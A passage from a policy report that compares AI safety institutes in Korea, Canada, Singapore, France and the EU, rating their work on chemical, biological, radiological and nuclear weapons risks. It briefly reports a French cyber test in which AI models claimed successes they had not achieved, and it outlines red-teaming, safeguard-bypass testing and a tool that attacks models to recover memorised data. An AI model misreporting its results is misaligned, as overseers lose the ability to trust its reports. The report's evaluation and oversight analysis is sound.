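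People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that detailed scores would have exposed the gap between Korean models and those of the big foreign companies. The science ministry has a stake in this because it leads a national project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The institute has also carried out safety evaluations for that project. The ministry therefore oversees the institute and sponsors some of the models it tests, which is a stronger argument for the institute's independence than the difficulty of hiring.

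In June 2026 the institute became more open. It released a detailed report on joint tests with Singapore's institute, which showed that AI agents could do their tasks well and still mishandle sensitive data. The director promised to publish as much as possible about future evaluations unless the company objected, although some models would stay anonymous. CBRN results may well remain an exception.

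The timing of the tests is a bigger weakness. In August 2026 the science ministry confirmed that the institute had evaluated none of the 42 models before release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?*. This matters greatly for weapons risks, because testing before release lets developers fix problems before the public gets a model, and a downloadable model can't be taken back once it is released.

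Korea had no legal channel for the institute to receive models before their release. In the US, five companies were giving the national institute early access. The ministry did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce a similar system. It replied that governments very rarely test commercial models and publish the results, and that the UK had done so only twice, both times with the US. That is a poor defence, since the same article describes a published UK test of a model that OpenAI had handed over before release.

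The director gave a somewhat more favourable account in a November interview published by ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. The director said the institute had taken part in assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. This need not contradict the August report, because an organisation can check a system before adopting it long after a developer has released the underlying model.

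Kim acknowledged that the institute lacks access to unreleased models. Companies don't grant access just because the institute wants to test a model, so Korea has to secure it through diplomacy and rules as well as better testing. The institute only supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

Agreements with the leading developers may help. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic in June that includes tests for misuse in Korean. Also in June, the institute signed one with OpenAI to share methods for evaluating safety in high-risk fields. As of the August report, none of these agreements had led to a pre-release test.

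The director also does not want the institute to do every test itself. Kim said, for example, that judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes quite different knowledge from judging whether it gets teenagers addicted. Kim therefore wants specialist companies to take on particular fields, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. This makes sense for a small team, but chemical weapons are an awkward field to hand to private firms because of the secrecy involved. The institute has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

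The institute is also taking on more work for the general public. It plans a website where people can report harm from AI, which may open in early 2027, and 80 volunteers have begun to send it examples of errors and risks. Its few specialists have to divide their time between weapons risks and all of this other work.

### Weapons work: 3 out of 3

As of November 2026, Korea's institute barely gets a 3. The two exchanges and the research on CBRN test questions would be enough for a 2. 김's September report raises it to a 3. In that report, the six testers run advanced models to find out, among other things, whether they provide dangerous biological information.

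Other evidence suggests the same but is inconclusive. The newspaper Electronic Times visited the institute for 정 (2026), *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* and described tests of potentially dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents. "National security" could include weapons, but the article's summary of the tests does not specify weapons.

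The institute has not published a biological test or its results, and there is no comparable report of chemical, radiological or nuclear tests. Without the September report, the rating would be a 2.

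## Canada and Singapore: an innovation department and a digital regulator that work through researchers

Canada and Singapore have set up their AI safety institutes in much the same way. In each country, officials in charge of the digital economy control policy and foreign contacts, and researchers outside the ministry do much of the technical work. Neither institute lists CBRN weapons among its topics. The known projects that officials have picked don't cover weapons either, so the omission doesn't seem to come only from letting researchers pick their own subjects.

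### Canada's office and its two research streams

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute sits inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research. A dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners.

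ISED therefore both hosts and steers the institute, which is a simpler arrangement than those in Japan and Korea. The minister of innovation, science and industry launched the institute, and Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, is now responsible for it.

Most of the research happens outside the office, in two streams. In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose projects and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds some of them with government money. In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency, carries out projects that serve the government's priorities. The launch announcement gave cybersecurity and joint work with other countries' institutes as examples of these priorities.

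The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. It names impersonation and fraud through synthetic content (images, audio, video or text made by AI), as well as systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". That wording is broad enough to cover a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, but the mandate doesn't mention weapons. Neither did the launch announcement, which listed disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference.

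### What Canada has paid for

The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million, equal to more than half of the institute's initial budget. CIFAR put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). At that pace the award would last about 11 years, although CIFAR announced further grants in early 2026. Its programme involved more than 55 experts in 2025, which is the closest available figure to a staff count, but most of them presumably work at universities and research institutes.

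Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefs Solomon for questions in Parliament, describes the projects in both streams. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four others, all on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Programme | Projects | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | Misinformation, models aligned with human values, safety in real-world use |
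| CIFAR Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | Synthetic content in the justice system, bias against dialects |
| CIFAR alignment grants, February 2026 | 4 | Game theory for groups of AI agents, corrective training, how models learn, rare failures |
| NRC government-directed projects | 13 | Include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, risks from autonomous agents, benchmarks and evaluations |

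Davidson gives three examples of the work from 2025. One team is building a system that helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation campaigns. Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal, is studying companion chatbots and how to protect vulnerable users from them. The Vector Institute in Toronto tested 11 leading AI models for reliability and accuracy.

The alignment projects are more theoretical. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, plus computing resources and expert support. They are part of an international programme led by the UK institute.

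One of them could still be useful for weapons work. Bei Jiang, a researcher at the University of Alberta, is studying how to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. The method would suit weapons safeguards, because a model that gives out a working recipe once in a million attempts is still dangerous. But Jiang's examples are more general, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other subtle violations of safety rules.

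None of these descriptions mentions CBRN weapons. The briefing note refers to "bioweapon development", but only as one of the risks that governments discussed at Bletchley. The institute's essay on openness about testing mentions CBRN datasets, so the institute has probably thought about CBRN tests. But the essay is advice on publishing results and does not show that the institute runs any such tests.

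### The June 2026 strategy

In its "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*), the government promised the institute another C$50 million for tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not give a period for the funding, so it is unclear whether the institute's annual budget will double. For comparison, the government also promised C$50 million to help artists and other creators use AI, and C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing power.

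A separate item in the strategy concerns "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". The government wants to work with the leading AI companies and international partners to protect people and critical systems from these threats. The strategy commits "Canada" to this work, drawing on the country's strengths in AI safety and cybersecurity, but does not name a responsible body. It could be the institute, a cybersecurity agency or both.

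The strategy does mention the police and the security and intelligence agencies in another item, on developing Canadian technology for fraud prevention, cyber defence and threat detection. They are partners there in using AI against threats, but their role in that item does not include finding out what a commercial model could do for an attacker.

Wählisch asked, about Germany, what happens if an institute's staff find something dangerous. In Canada, that question therefore has no clear public answer. If a Canadian evaluation showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, the ISED office would presumably call the security agencies, but the strategy does not require the office to call or the agencies to act.

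### Canada's foreign contacts

Solomon renewed Canada's partnership with the UK on AI security in London on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists three areas of work: shared security standards, better exchange of information, and closer technical cooperation between the two institutes. The governments also plan regular exchanges on the abilities of advanced models and on evaluation methods. The UK Cabinet Office published the same text as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

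The two governments' most interesting promise for weapons work is to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence. The UK institute has tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, so these channels could let Canadian officials see findings that the UK would not publish.

The statement does not mention CBRN risks, and its one example of Five Eyes cooperation on AI is a June 2026 joint warning about cyber risks. The governments have promised only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

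Most of Canada's other contacts also go through ISED and its ministers. The institute's cooperation agreement with Australia is between the two countries' industry departments. According to ISED's briefing note, the institute hosted the International Network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver, and, with Australia, leads the Network's research on synthetic content. The institute also has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments.

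In September 2026 Solomon convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he had also talked with foreign counterparts about creating an international body for AI safety. So an AI minister is doing work that a foreign minister might otherwise do. None of these statements mentions the officials who represent Canada in disarmament talks.

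### Singapore's university centre and its regulator

In 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the country's AI safety institute. Singapore had opened the centre in 2022 to develop technologies that protect privacy and make digital services trustworthy.

The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA is the "overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA develops baseline policy, handles relations with other institutes and governments, and works with the centre on technical matters. In this report's terms, NTU is the host body and IMDA is the steering body. IMDA comes under the Ministry of Digital Development and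 Information (MDDI), so its minister would naturally answer for the institute.

IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) presents this as a way to combine research, policy and industry. It lists MDDI, IMDA and the National Research Foundation (a state research funder) as the government bodies involved, but not the defence or foreign ministries. Japan's institute, by contrast, gave both ministries seats on its council from the start.

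Singapore's funding is not comparable to Canada's, though the figures look similar. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* reports a grant of S$50 million from IMDA and the research foundation, starting in October 2022. The centre's director, Lam Kwok Yan, says the grant covers five years, so it should run out in 2027. It began before the centre became an AI safety institute and also pays for research on digital identity and secure computing, and for training 100 researchers. There is no separate public figure for AI safety or for the institute's staff.

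IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute:

- methods for testing and evaluating AI models
- safe design, development and deployment of models
- content assurance, which means reducing the risks of AI-generated content
- governance and policy

The Digital Trust Centre lists the same areas on its home page as "initial areas of interest". A test for weapons risks would fit easily under evaluation, or under Canada's mandate on dangerous systems, but neither institute has publicly included one.

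### Languages and agents

The institute's current work is narrower than the four areas suggest. It now mainly tests whether models work safely in different languages and cultures, and whether AI agents can do tasks without causing harm. It also studies effects on society, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on AI or habitually letting it think for them.

Singapore's institute does much of its testing jointly with other countries. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks into other languages, and with Canada's to check whether an AI model that marks other models' answers is consistent across languages. Its test of data leaks with Korea's institute covered 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work.

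In the International Network's third joint testing exercise, institutes tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*. The exercise was close to security work, but a similar one on chemistry or biology would be harder to organise because ten governments would have to agree on who may see the questions.

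In 2026 the institute also published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In the challenge, participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI apps leak data in English and regional languages. They found that the apps' protections were inconsistent and often inadequate in the regional languages. The Consensus, which came out of an international scientific meeting, notes that misuse of AI grew over the past year. A companion report covers managing the risks of autonomous agents. Misuse can include weapons, but the Consensus sets priorities for researchers everywhere, so it is weak evidence of what Singapore's institute itself plans to do.

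In October 2026, IMDA announced a testing guide for AI agents, an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, and a taskforce on cyber threats that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The guide takes organisations through four steps, including identifying risks, designing tests and analysing the results, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. All three initiatives mainly help organisations that use AI or have to defend their computer systems.

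### Who deals with security risks in Singapore

In Singapore, a different body, the Cyber Security Agency, assesses AI's cyber risks. In April 2026 the agency warned that advanced models could reportedly cut the time to find and exploit software flaws from months to hours, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026). The agency had seen no sign of such misuse.

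The following month, members of parliament asked about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. MDDI (2026) replied that the government had no access to Mythos and so could not test it. The Cyber Security Agency led the assessment, using published evaluations, threat intelligence, and contacts with AI companies. MDDI did not mention the AI safety institute, even though the questions were about an AI model's dangerous abilities and the ministry oversees the institute's steering body.

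In July a member of parliament asked how Singapore would cope with a US order barring foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) answered that access to the most advanced models was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research. Such access also matters for weapons evaluations, because evaluators can learn little about what the newest model can do by testing last year's.

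Singapore's government has also sought agreements with AI companies. In June, IMDA signed one with Microsoft that covers research on AI safety and security, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access (Malay Mail, 2026). The two also planned to explore ways to test advanced models (Lee, 2026). In October, Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models, under an agreement signed by MDDI (Koh, 2026). The university centre signed neither agreement, which fits the general pattern of officials handling outside contacts.

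Responsibility for AI and CBRN weapons is much less clear. Singapore has the biological expertise that work on these risks would need, but much of it is in the defence sector. DSO National Laboratories, the defence research organisation, is developing a maximum containment laboratory for handling the most dangerous pathogens. *Developing a Maximum Containment Laboratory* (Tan, 2026) gives three reasons for it, none related to AI: safe work with lethal pathogens, preparation for outbreaks, and national security, by which Tan means depending less on foreign facilities during a health emergency.

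DSO's scientists would be well placed to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was sound, but nobody has announced that they have helped to test a model. The institute's description of its partnerships covers foreign institutes and regional partners, but not DSO. Korea's institute, by contrast, took its American visitors to the national defence research agency.

*Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies at Singapore's NTU, warns that AI could amplify biological risks if people misuse it. It calls for Southeast Asian countries to cooperate on rules for AI-powered biotechnology. NTU also houses the institute that tests AI models, but that institute and RSIS apparently have no joint project, even though RSIS writes about AI and biological weapons.

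### How researchers and officials choose topics

Canada's grant scheme can only fund work that applicants propose, and most applicants are AI researchers, who propose work that suits their training. Three of the four alignment grants went to holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts that the government funds through its AI strategy, and the fourth went to a professor who proposed using simulated physics data. These researchers can explain a lot about why a model misbehaves, but it takes a chemist or a biologist to judge whether its instructions for making a toxin would work.

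Weapons research also fits poorly with an academic career. Professors need to publish, which secrecy makes difficult, and their students may lack the clearance to see classified data. A funder that waits for good proposals will probably receive few on CBRN weapons, even if nobody objects to the subject.

CIFAR could ask for CBRN projects rather than wait for researchers to propose them. It got four projects on alignment because it joined a funding programme on alignment. A call for better CBRN evaluations, with access to suitable experts and a plan for handling secret results, would probably attract applicants too. The lack of such projects reflects the choice of calls as much as applicants' interests.

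Under government direction, ISED does not have to wait for a proposal and could ask the NRC to study biological risks at any time. Yet the known topics of the NRC's 13 projects are deepfakes, robots, agents, and evaluations in general. ISED funds both the grants and the government-directed stream, and neither has produced a public project on CBRN weapons. If grants were the main reason for this gap, the government-directed stream should have filled it.

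The comparison could miss work on weapons, because the briefing note gives only examples of the NRC's projects, and the benchmarks and evaluations it mentions could cover dangerous abilities. A secret project on weapons would also be much more likely in the government-directed stream than among CIFAR's grants, and the government would have good reason to leave it out of a public note.

In Singapore, companies have more influence. The Digital Trust Centre designs its grant calls around "industry problem statements", which describe what businesses want researchers to solve. One aim is to create intellectual property that gives Singapore a competitive edge. Businesses such as banks have good reason to worry about leaked customer data and unreliable AI agents, but they are unlikely to submit problem statements about nerve agents.

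The centre and IMDA plan the institute's joint tests with foreign institutes, and these tests have also concentrated on languages and agents. This specialisation is sensible for a small country with several official languages, since the UK and the US are unlikely to check how a model behaves in Malay or Tamil. It would also be wasteful for every institute to write its own set of biology questions. But specialisation only works for weapons risks if the countries that test for them share the results, and Singapore has no access to Canada's Five Eyes channels.

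Each government's purpose probably explains what its institute studies better than the method of choosing projects does. In its strategy, ISED treats trust as the condition for getting Canadians to use AI. The Digital Trust Centre wants Singapore to be a trusted hub in the digital economy. Fraud, deepfakes, bias and leaks put customers off, so they are natural subjects for both institutes. A chemical attack planned with a chatbot would be far worse than any of these, but fear of such an attack is unlikely to stop a company from buying AI software.

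### Weapons work: 0 out of 3 for both

Canada's institute gets a 0, though it is close to a 1. Its mandate covers dangerous systems but doesn't name CBRN risks, and its essay mentions CBRN datasets only as an example of information to withhold. The rating would rise to 1 if the institute named these risks in its plans for the new evaluation money, and to 2 if the exchanges with the UK turned out to cover them.

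Singapore's institute also gets a 0, with less doubt. It has published more joint tests than Canada's institute, but they cover languages, data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The agreement with Anthropic could change the score if the technical exchanges include biology or chemistry.

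## France: joint steering by the defence and national security secretariat

France is the best test of whether closeness to the security services matters. The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the economy ministry jointly steer the French institute. No security body has as large a role in running any of the other five institutes. In December 2026, almost two years after its launch, the French institute presented CBRN risks as one of its four main lines of work. A technical report released the same day covered cybersecurity instead.

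### Four members and no legal personality

INESIA is the French acronym for the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI. Clara Chappaz, then the secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025). France was about to host an international AI summit in Paris and needed a counterpart to the institutes that other governments had set up. The government brought together four existing organisations instead of creating a new one.

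| Member | What it is | Experience relevant to testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The state's cybersecurity agency | Led a joint analysis of cyber risks from AI in 2025 |
| Inria | A public research institute for computing | Leads the research programme on evaluation |
| LNE | A testing and measurement laboratory | More than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems |
| PEReN | A digital regulation unit at the economy ministry | Works with Inria on the algorithms of large online platforms |

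Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality. Such a body can't normally hire people, sign contracts or hold money in its own name. INESIA therefore has no host body in the sense used for the other institutes. Its researchers and engineers come from its four members.

The arrangement let France start quickly. Le Voyer said that the four had been working together on these topics for more than a year, and that Inria's agreements with the other three were even older. The arrangement also let France join the other institutes at little cost. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, quotes the government's hope that INESIA would "play a full role" in the International Network.

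The drawbacks are similar to those of Japan's "virtual organization", although France has far fewer parties to coordinate. If an AI company offered early access to a new model, one of the members or a ministry would presumably have to sign the agreement. The members would then have to decide who may see the model, whose computers it runs on and who keeps the results. These ordinary administrative problems get harder when the results are secret.

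None of the four is a weapons laboratory. LNE has tested AI for more than 15 years, but mainly in language processing, image processing and robotics. ANSSI's specialists know how attackers break into computers. Together the four can design a sound test of an AI model, but they would need outside specialists to judge the model's answers, as Canada's AI researchers would.

INESIA's members have worked with outside bodies before. ANSSI prepared *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of cyber risks from AI, with the other three members, the privacy regulator CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Foreign bodies, including Germany's and Canada's cybersecurity authorities, signed the English version. INESIA could bring in the defence ministry's weapons specialists in the same way, without making them members.

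### What the SGDSN adds

The SGDSN's main job is coordinating ministries' work on security. Its head writes in the annual report that this coordination has become more central than ever, because threats increasingly overlap and adversaries use "hybrid" methods, such as combining cyberattacks with disinformation. AI and CBRN weapons pose the same kind of problem, because the people who understand the models, the people who understand the pathogens and the people who would respond to an attack all work in different places.

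The secretariat also has direct authority over ANSSI, one of INESIA's members. The government established ANSSI in its present form by decree in 2009, as a service attached to the SGDSN, according to the record of a National Assembly hearing. ANSSI oversees the security of the state's information systems and advises operators of vital infrastructure. The SGDSN can therefore assign its own agency's staff to INESIA's work, whereas Japan's security ministries at first had only seats on a committee.

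Another service under the SGDSN, Viginum, detects foreign interference online. It is not a formal member of INESIA, but the institute studies a closely related subject.

The SGDSN is also usually said to help control arms exports, keep sensitive research out of foreign weapons programmes, and prepare the country for CBRN attacks. Officials who do this work would know which knowledge the state already tries to protect, so they could help testers check whether an AI model reveals it. But in their public accounts of INESIA, its members don't say that these officials take part, so INESIA may not be able to draw on all of the SGDSN's expertise.

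There is better evidence that it is close to the country's leaders. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defence council meeting to AI on 14 October 2026. The SGDSN is the council's secretariat and already prepares such meetings, so a serious finding about a model could reach the president through it.

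The next step after such a finding is clearer in France than in Canada, because the researchers would report to a steering body whose job is to alert and coordinate the other ministries. But this arrangement is not a published procedure, and political attention doesn't always lead to quick action. Loupia notes that the National Assembly had yet to debate a cybersecurity law in full session nearly two years after the EU's deadline for it.

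### The economy ministry's side

The other steering body is the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. In the launch documents, its concerns seemed at least as important as the SGDSN's. LNE listed INESIA's three missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The government's plan for AI, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presented the institute as a way to create trust. The same passage promised debates about AI in cafés around the country and a role for workers and trade unions.

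Le Voyer said that INESIA differed from other institutes because it worked within a regulatory framework, the EU's AI Act, and would not deal only with security. It would develop measures and test procedures for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. These articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so this work, though important, has little to do with weapons such as nerve agents.

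Inria's plans at the time were also mostly civilian. With LNE, the AI platform Hugging Face and others, it was going to publish a ranking of how well language models perform in French. One test would use questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

The three missions suggest that the DGE handles reliability and regulation, while the SGDSN handles the security of advanced models. This is an inference, since the members describe the steering only as joint. In practice, the work doesn't always follow this division. PEReN, which sits at the economy ministry, wrote the December report on cyberattacks with ANSSI and Inria. The DGE has also worked on security. In 2025 the AI minister told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were all contributing to an update of the national strategic review, the government's assessment of threats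 to the country.

The two bodies could still want different things. The DGE, as a directorate for enterprise, wants French AI companies to grow, and Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the US and China in building models. Suppose INESIA found that a French model gave out dangerous chemical knowledge. The DGE would worry about the company's reputation and the SGDSN about misuse, so both might prefer not to publish the finding. Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict of interest, but it is the only body steering Korea's institute. In France, the SGDSN could at least insist that the company fix the problem, even if the public never heard about it.

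### Money that is hard to trace

Because INESIA is a partnership, much of its funding is probably spread across its members' budgets. LNE says that France 2030, a large public investment plan, supports the institute. The clearest figure for research on evaluation is in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), which reports that Inria has launched a €13.5 million programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Le Voyer described a research programme as one of INESIA's missions, also run by Inria in its role as the state's agency for digital research programmes. This looks like the same programme, although LaLIST doesn't mention INESIA by name.

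The security budget is much larger but covers far more than AI. The Sénat, the upper house, reported a 2025 budget of €425 million for coordinating security and defence, down from €438 million in 2024. It pays for cybersecurity, protection against foreign digital interference and support for the intelligence services. An €8 million cut in the SGDSN's share affected ANSSI and Viginum, so INESIA began work in a year when the SGDSN had less to spend. The Sénat later judged that the 2025 allocation had been too small and had needed topping up during the year, and it reported an increase for 2026.

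The government's budget bill for 2027 had no article on AI, according to *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026). In June, the prime minister had promised €655 million for AI, but the sum didn't clearly appear in the bill.

Boero also reports the creation of a dedicated AI authority called ARIANE. A separate authority could have its own staff and budget, which INESIA lacks, but it could also become one more body for the others to coordinate with. ANSSI's account of INESIA from two months later doesn't mention ARIANE, and still describes INESIA as a group of four members under the SGDSN and the DGE.

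In a report on the national AI strategy, France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the governance of AI policy remained complex, despite some improvements and several cases of successful coordination. This finding was about AI policy as a whole. INESIA could be evidence of either improvement or complexity, because the government avoided adding another agency but did add a partnership with two steering bodies. In the auditors' breakdown of the strategy's second phase, which began in 2023, none of the main headings was specifically for safety. They were higher education and research, generative AI, embedded and energy-saving AI, and the use of AI by companies.

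France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) wants INESIA to do much more. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a European network of public and private bodies that evaluate models, built around INESIA and Europe's leading AI laboratories. INESIA would then need to make agreements with companies and foreign governments, which is awkward for a body without legal personality.

### What INESIA presented in December 2026

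INESIA held a public day on AI evaluation and security on 7 December 2026. Boursorama described its publications that day as its first. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, researchers, engineers and national security experts had worked on four subjects:

- cybersecurity: how far models can contribute to an attack on a computer system
- AI agents, for which ANSSI gives the same description as for cybersecurity, probably by mistake
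- CBRN and explosives risks: what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share
- information manipulation: how models position themselves towards narratives in public debate

All of this work is meant to help the state adapt to the risks AI poses to national security. That is a narrower purpose than the trust and product regulation of early 2025, although ANSSI says the work also supports the AI Act. The list matches the SGDSN's own services quite closely, since cybersecurity is ANSSI's field and foreign information manipulation is Viginum's.

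The SGDSN's influence is a plausible reason for the shift, but there are others. The day was about national security, so the organisers would naturally have left out the work on French exam questions. Institutes elsewhere, including those under civilian ministries, had also moved towards security.

The cyber report shows that INESIA's members can publish detailed findings when they choose to. Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, describes tests on a replica road tunnel and on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the tunnel test, AI models took control of the fans. Boero concluded overall that the models stumbled as often as they impressed, and that they still claimed successes they hadn't achieved.

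That last finding matters for weapons too. A tester can check whether the fans in a replica tunnel have changed speed. It is harder to check whether a model's recipe for a toxin would work, and following the recipe might be illegal. The person marking the answer has to know enough chemistry to recognise a confidently worded mistake. Otherwise the test will overstate the danger, or miss it when a correct answer looks odd.

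That week, three of the members and CNIL also released PANAME, a free tool that checks whether an AI model has memorised personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). It attacks a model to recover what the model has stored, which makes it at least technically related to a test for dangerous knowledge. But its purpose is privacy, so it doesn't count as weapons work.

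For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods and build French red-teaming skills. It also wants to follow up on the diagnosis of incidents, work more closely with other French evaluators and increase technical cooperation with institutes abroad. Any of these could help with weapons risks, but none is specific to them, and INESIA doesn't mention the diplomats who represent France in disarmament talks in this list.

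### Weapons work that stays unpublished

ANSSI sums up the CBRN work in one sentence, without saying which models the researchers tested, who marked the answers or whether any model revealed anything serious. It links to a report on cybersecurity but not to one on biology or chemistry. It mentions specific uses for the other work, such as advice on deploying AI agents and detecting foreign manipulation, but none for the CBRN findings.

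A test of this kind usually begins with questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon. The testers record whether the model refuses, try to get around its safeguards, and ask experts to grade its answers. The results show whether the model can answer such questions and whether its safeguards prevent it from doing so, but not whether a novice could use the answers to make a weapon. Uplift studies test that.

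There are good reasons to keep even this simpler kind of result secret. A would-be poisoner could use a table of scores to choose a model. The questions can be just as sensitive, because a well-chosen question reveals which steps are difficult and which substances the state worries about. Publication is less risky in cybersecurity, because a company can usually repair a flaw before anyone describes it in public, whereas nobody can repair a pathogen's properties in this way.

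Security bodies are also used to working out of public view. Unlike an academic, an SGDSN official can complete a piece of work by sending the prime minister a classified note. The SGDSN's role may therefore make weapons work more likely but also harder to see. INESIA could have begun testing models for CBRN risks in early 2025 or only shortly before the December event, and the public record would look the same.

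Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside scientists can't point out badly designed questions, other institutes can't reuse a test they have never seen, and a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The French government could address much of this privately by warning the company and sharing methods with trusted partners. It could also publish the method and withhold the questions and scores, much as the Canadian institute has recommended, but ANSSI's sentence contains no such commitment.

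Secret results also have limited value for regulation. The police or the intelligence services can use findings that only a few officials may read, but such findings are weak evidence against a company, which will want to see and contest them. France would therefore have to share its findings outside the SGDSN's circle before the EU AI Office could make much use of them.

### Weapons work: 3 out of 3

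INESIA gets a 3 because ANSSI, one of its members, says its researchers have worked on measuring the sensitive biological and chemical knowledge that models provide, which requires testing the models. This evidence is slightly firmer than that for Korea's 3, which depends on a news report about tests for biological information. As in Korea, there is no public sign of model tests covering radiological or nuclear weapons, though the French heading includes them.

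The rating is far from certain because it depends on one sentence in a short web page that also contains an apparent copying error. The sentence describes what the researchers set out to measure but gives no results. If they had so far only developed the method, the score should be 2. A score of 1 or 0 would be hard to defend now, although INESIA would have scored 0 based on the missions LNE and Inria described at its launch, when the SGDSN was already one of its two steering bodies.

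## The EU AI Office: a regulator inside the Commission

The EU AI Office is the only one of the six bodies that can force a company to share information about a model. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers who fail to assess whether their most advanced models could help someone make a CBRN weapon. Its safety staff come mostly from technical fields such as cybersecurity, and it pays outside groups to design and run CBRN tests. The officials who deal with actual weapons threats work in other parts of the Commission, in the EU's diplomatic service and in national governments.

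### One directorate, six units

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The office is now Directorate A of that department, and the Commission steers it through its ordinary chain of command. The responsible politician is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Every member state has a representative on the European AI Board, but the board only advises and coordinates.

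The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", enforce the AI Act. The other four work on research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and AI in health and life science. The same directorate therefore both promotes and regulates AI, a conflict of interest similar to that of Korea's science ministry.

The AI Office's safety unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the office was created. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office also lacked a lead scientific adviser at the time, a post that has since gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford.

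### Staff on short contracts

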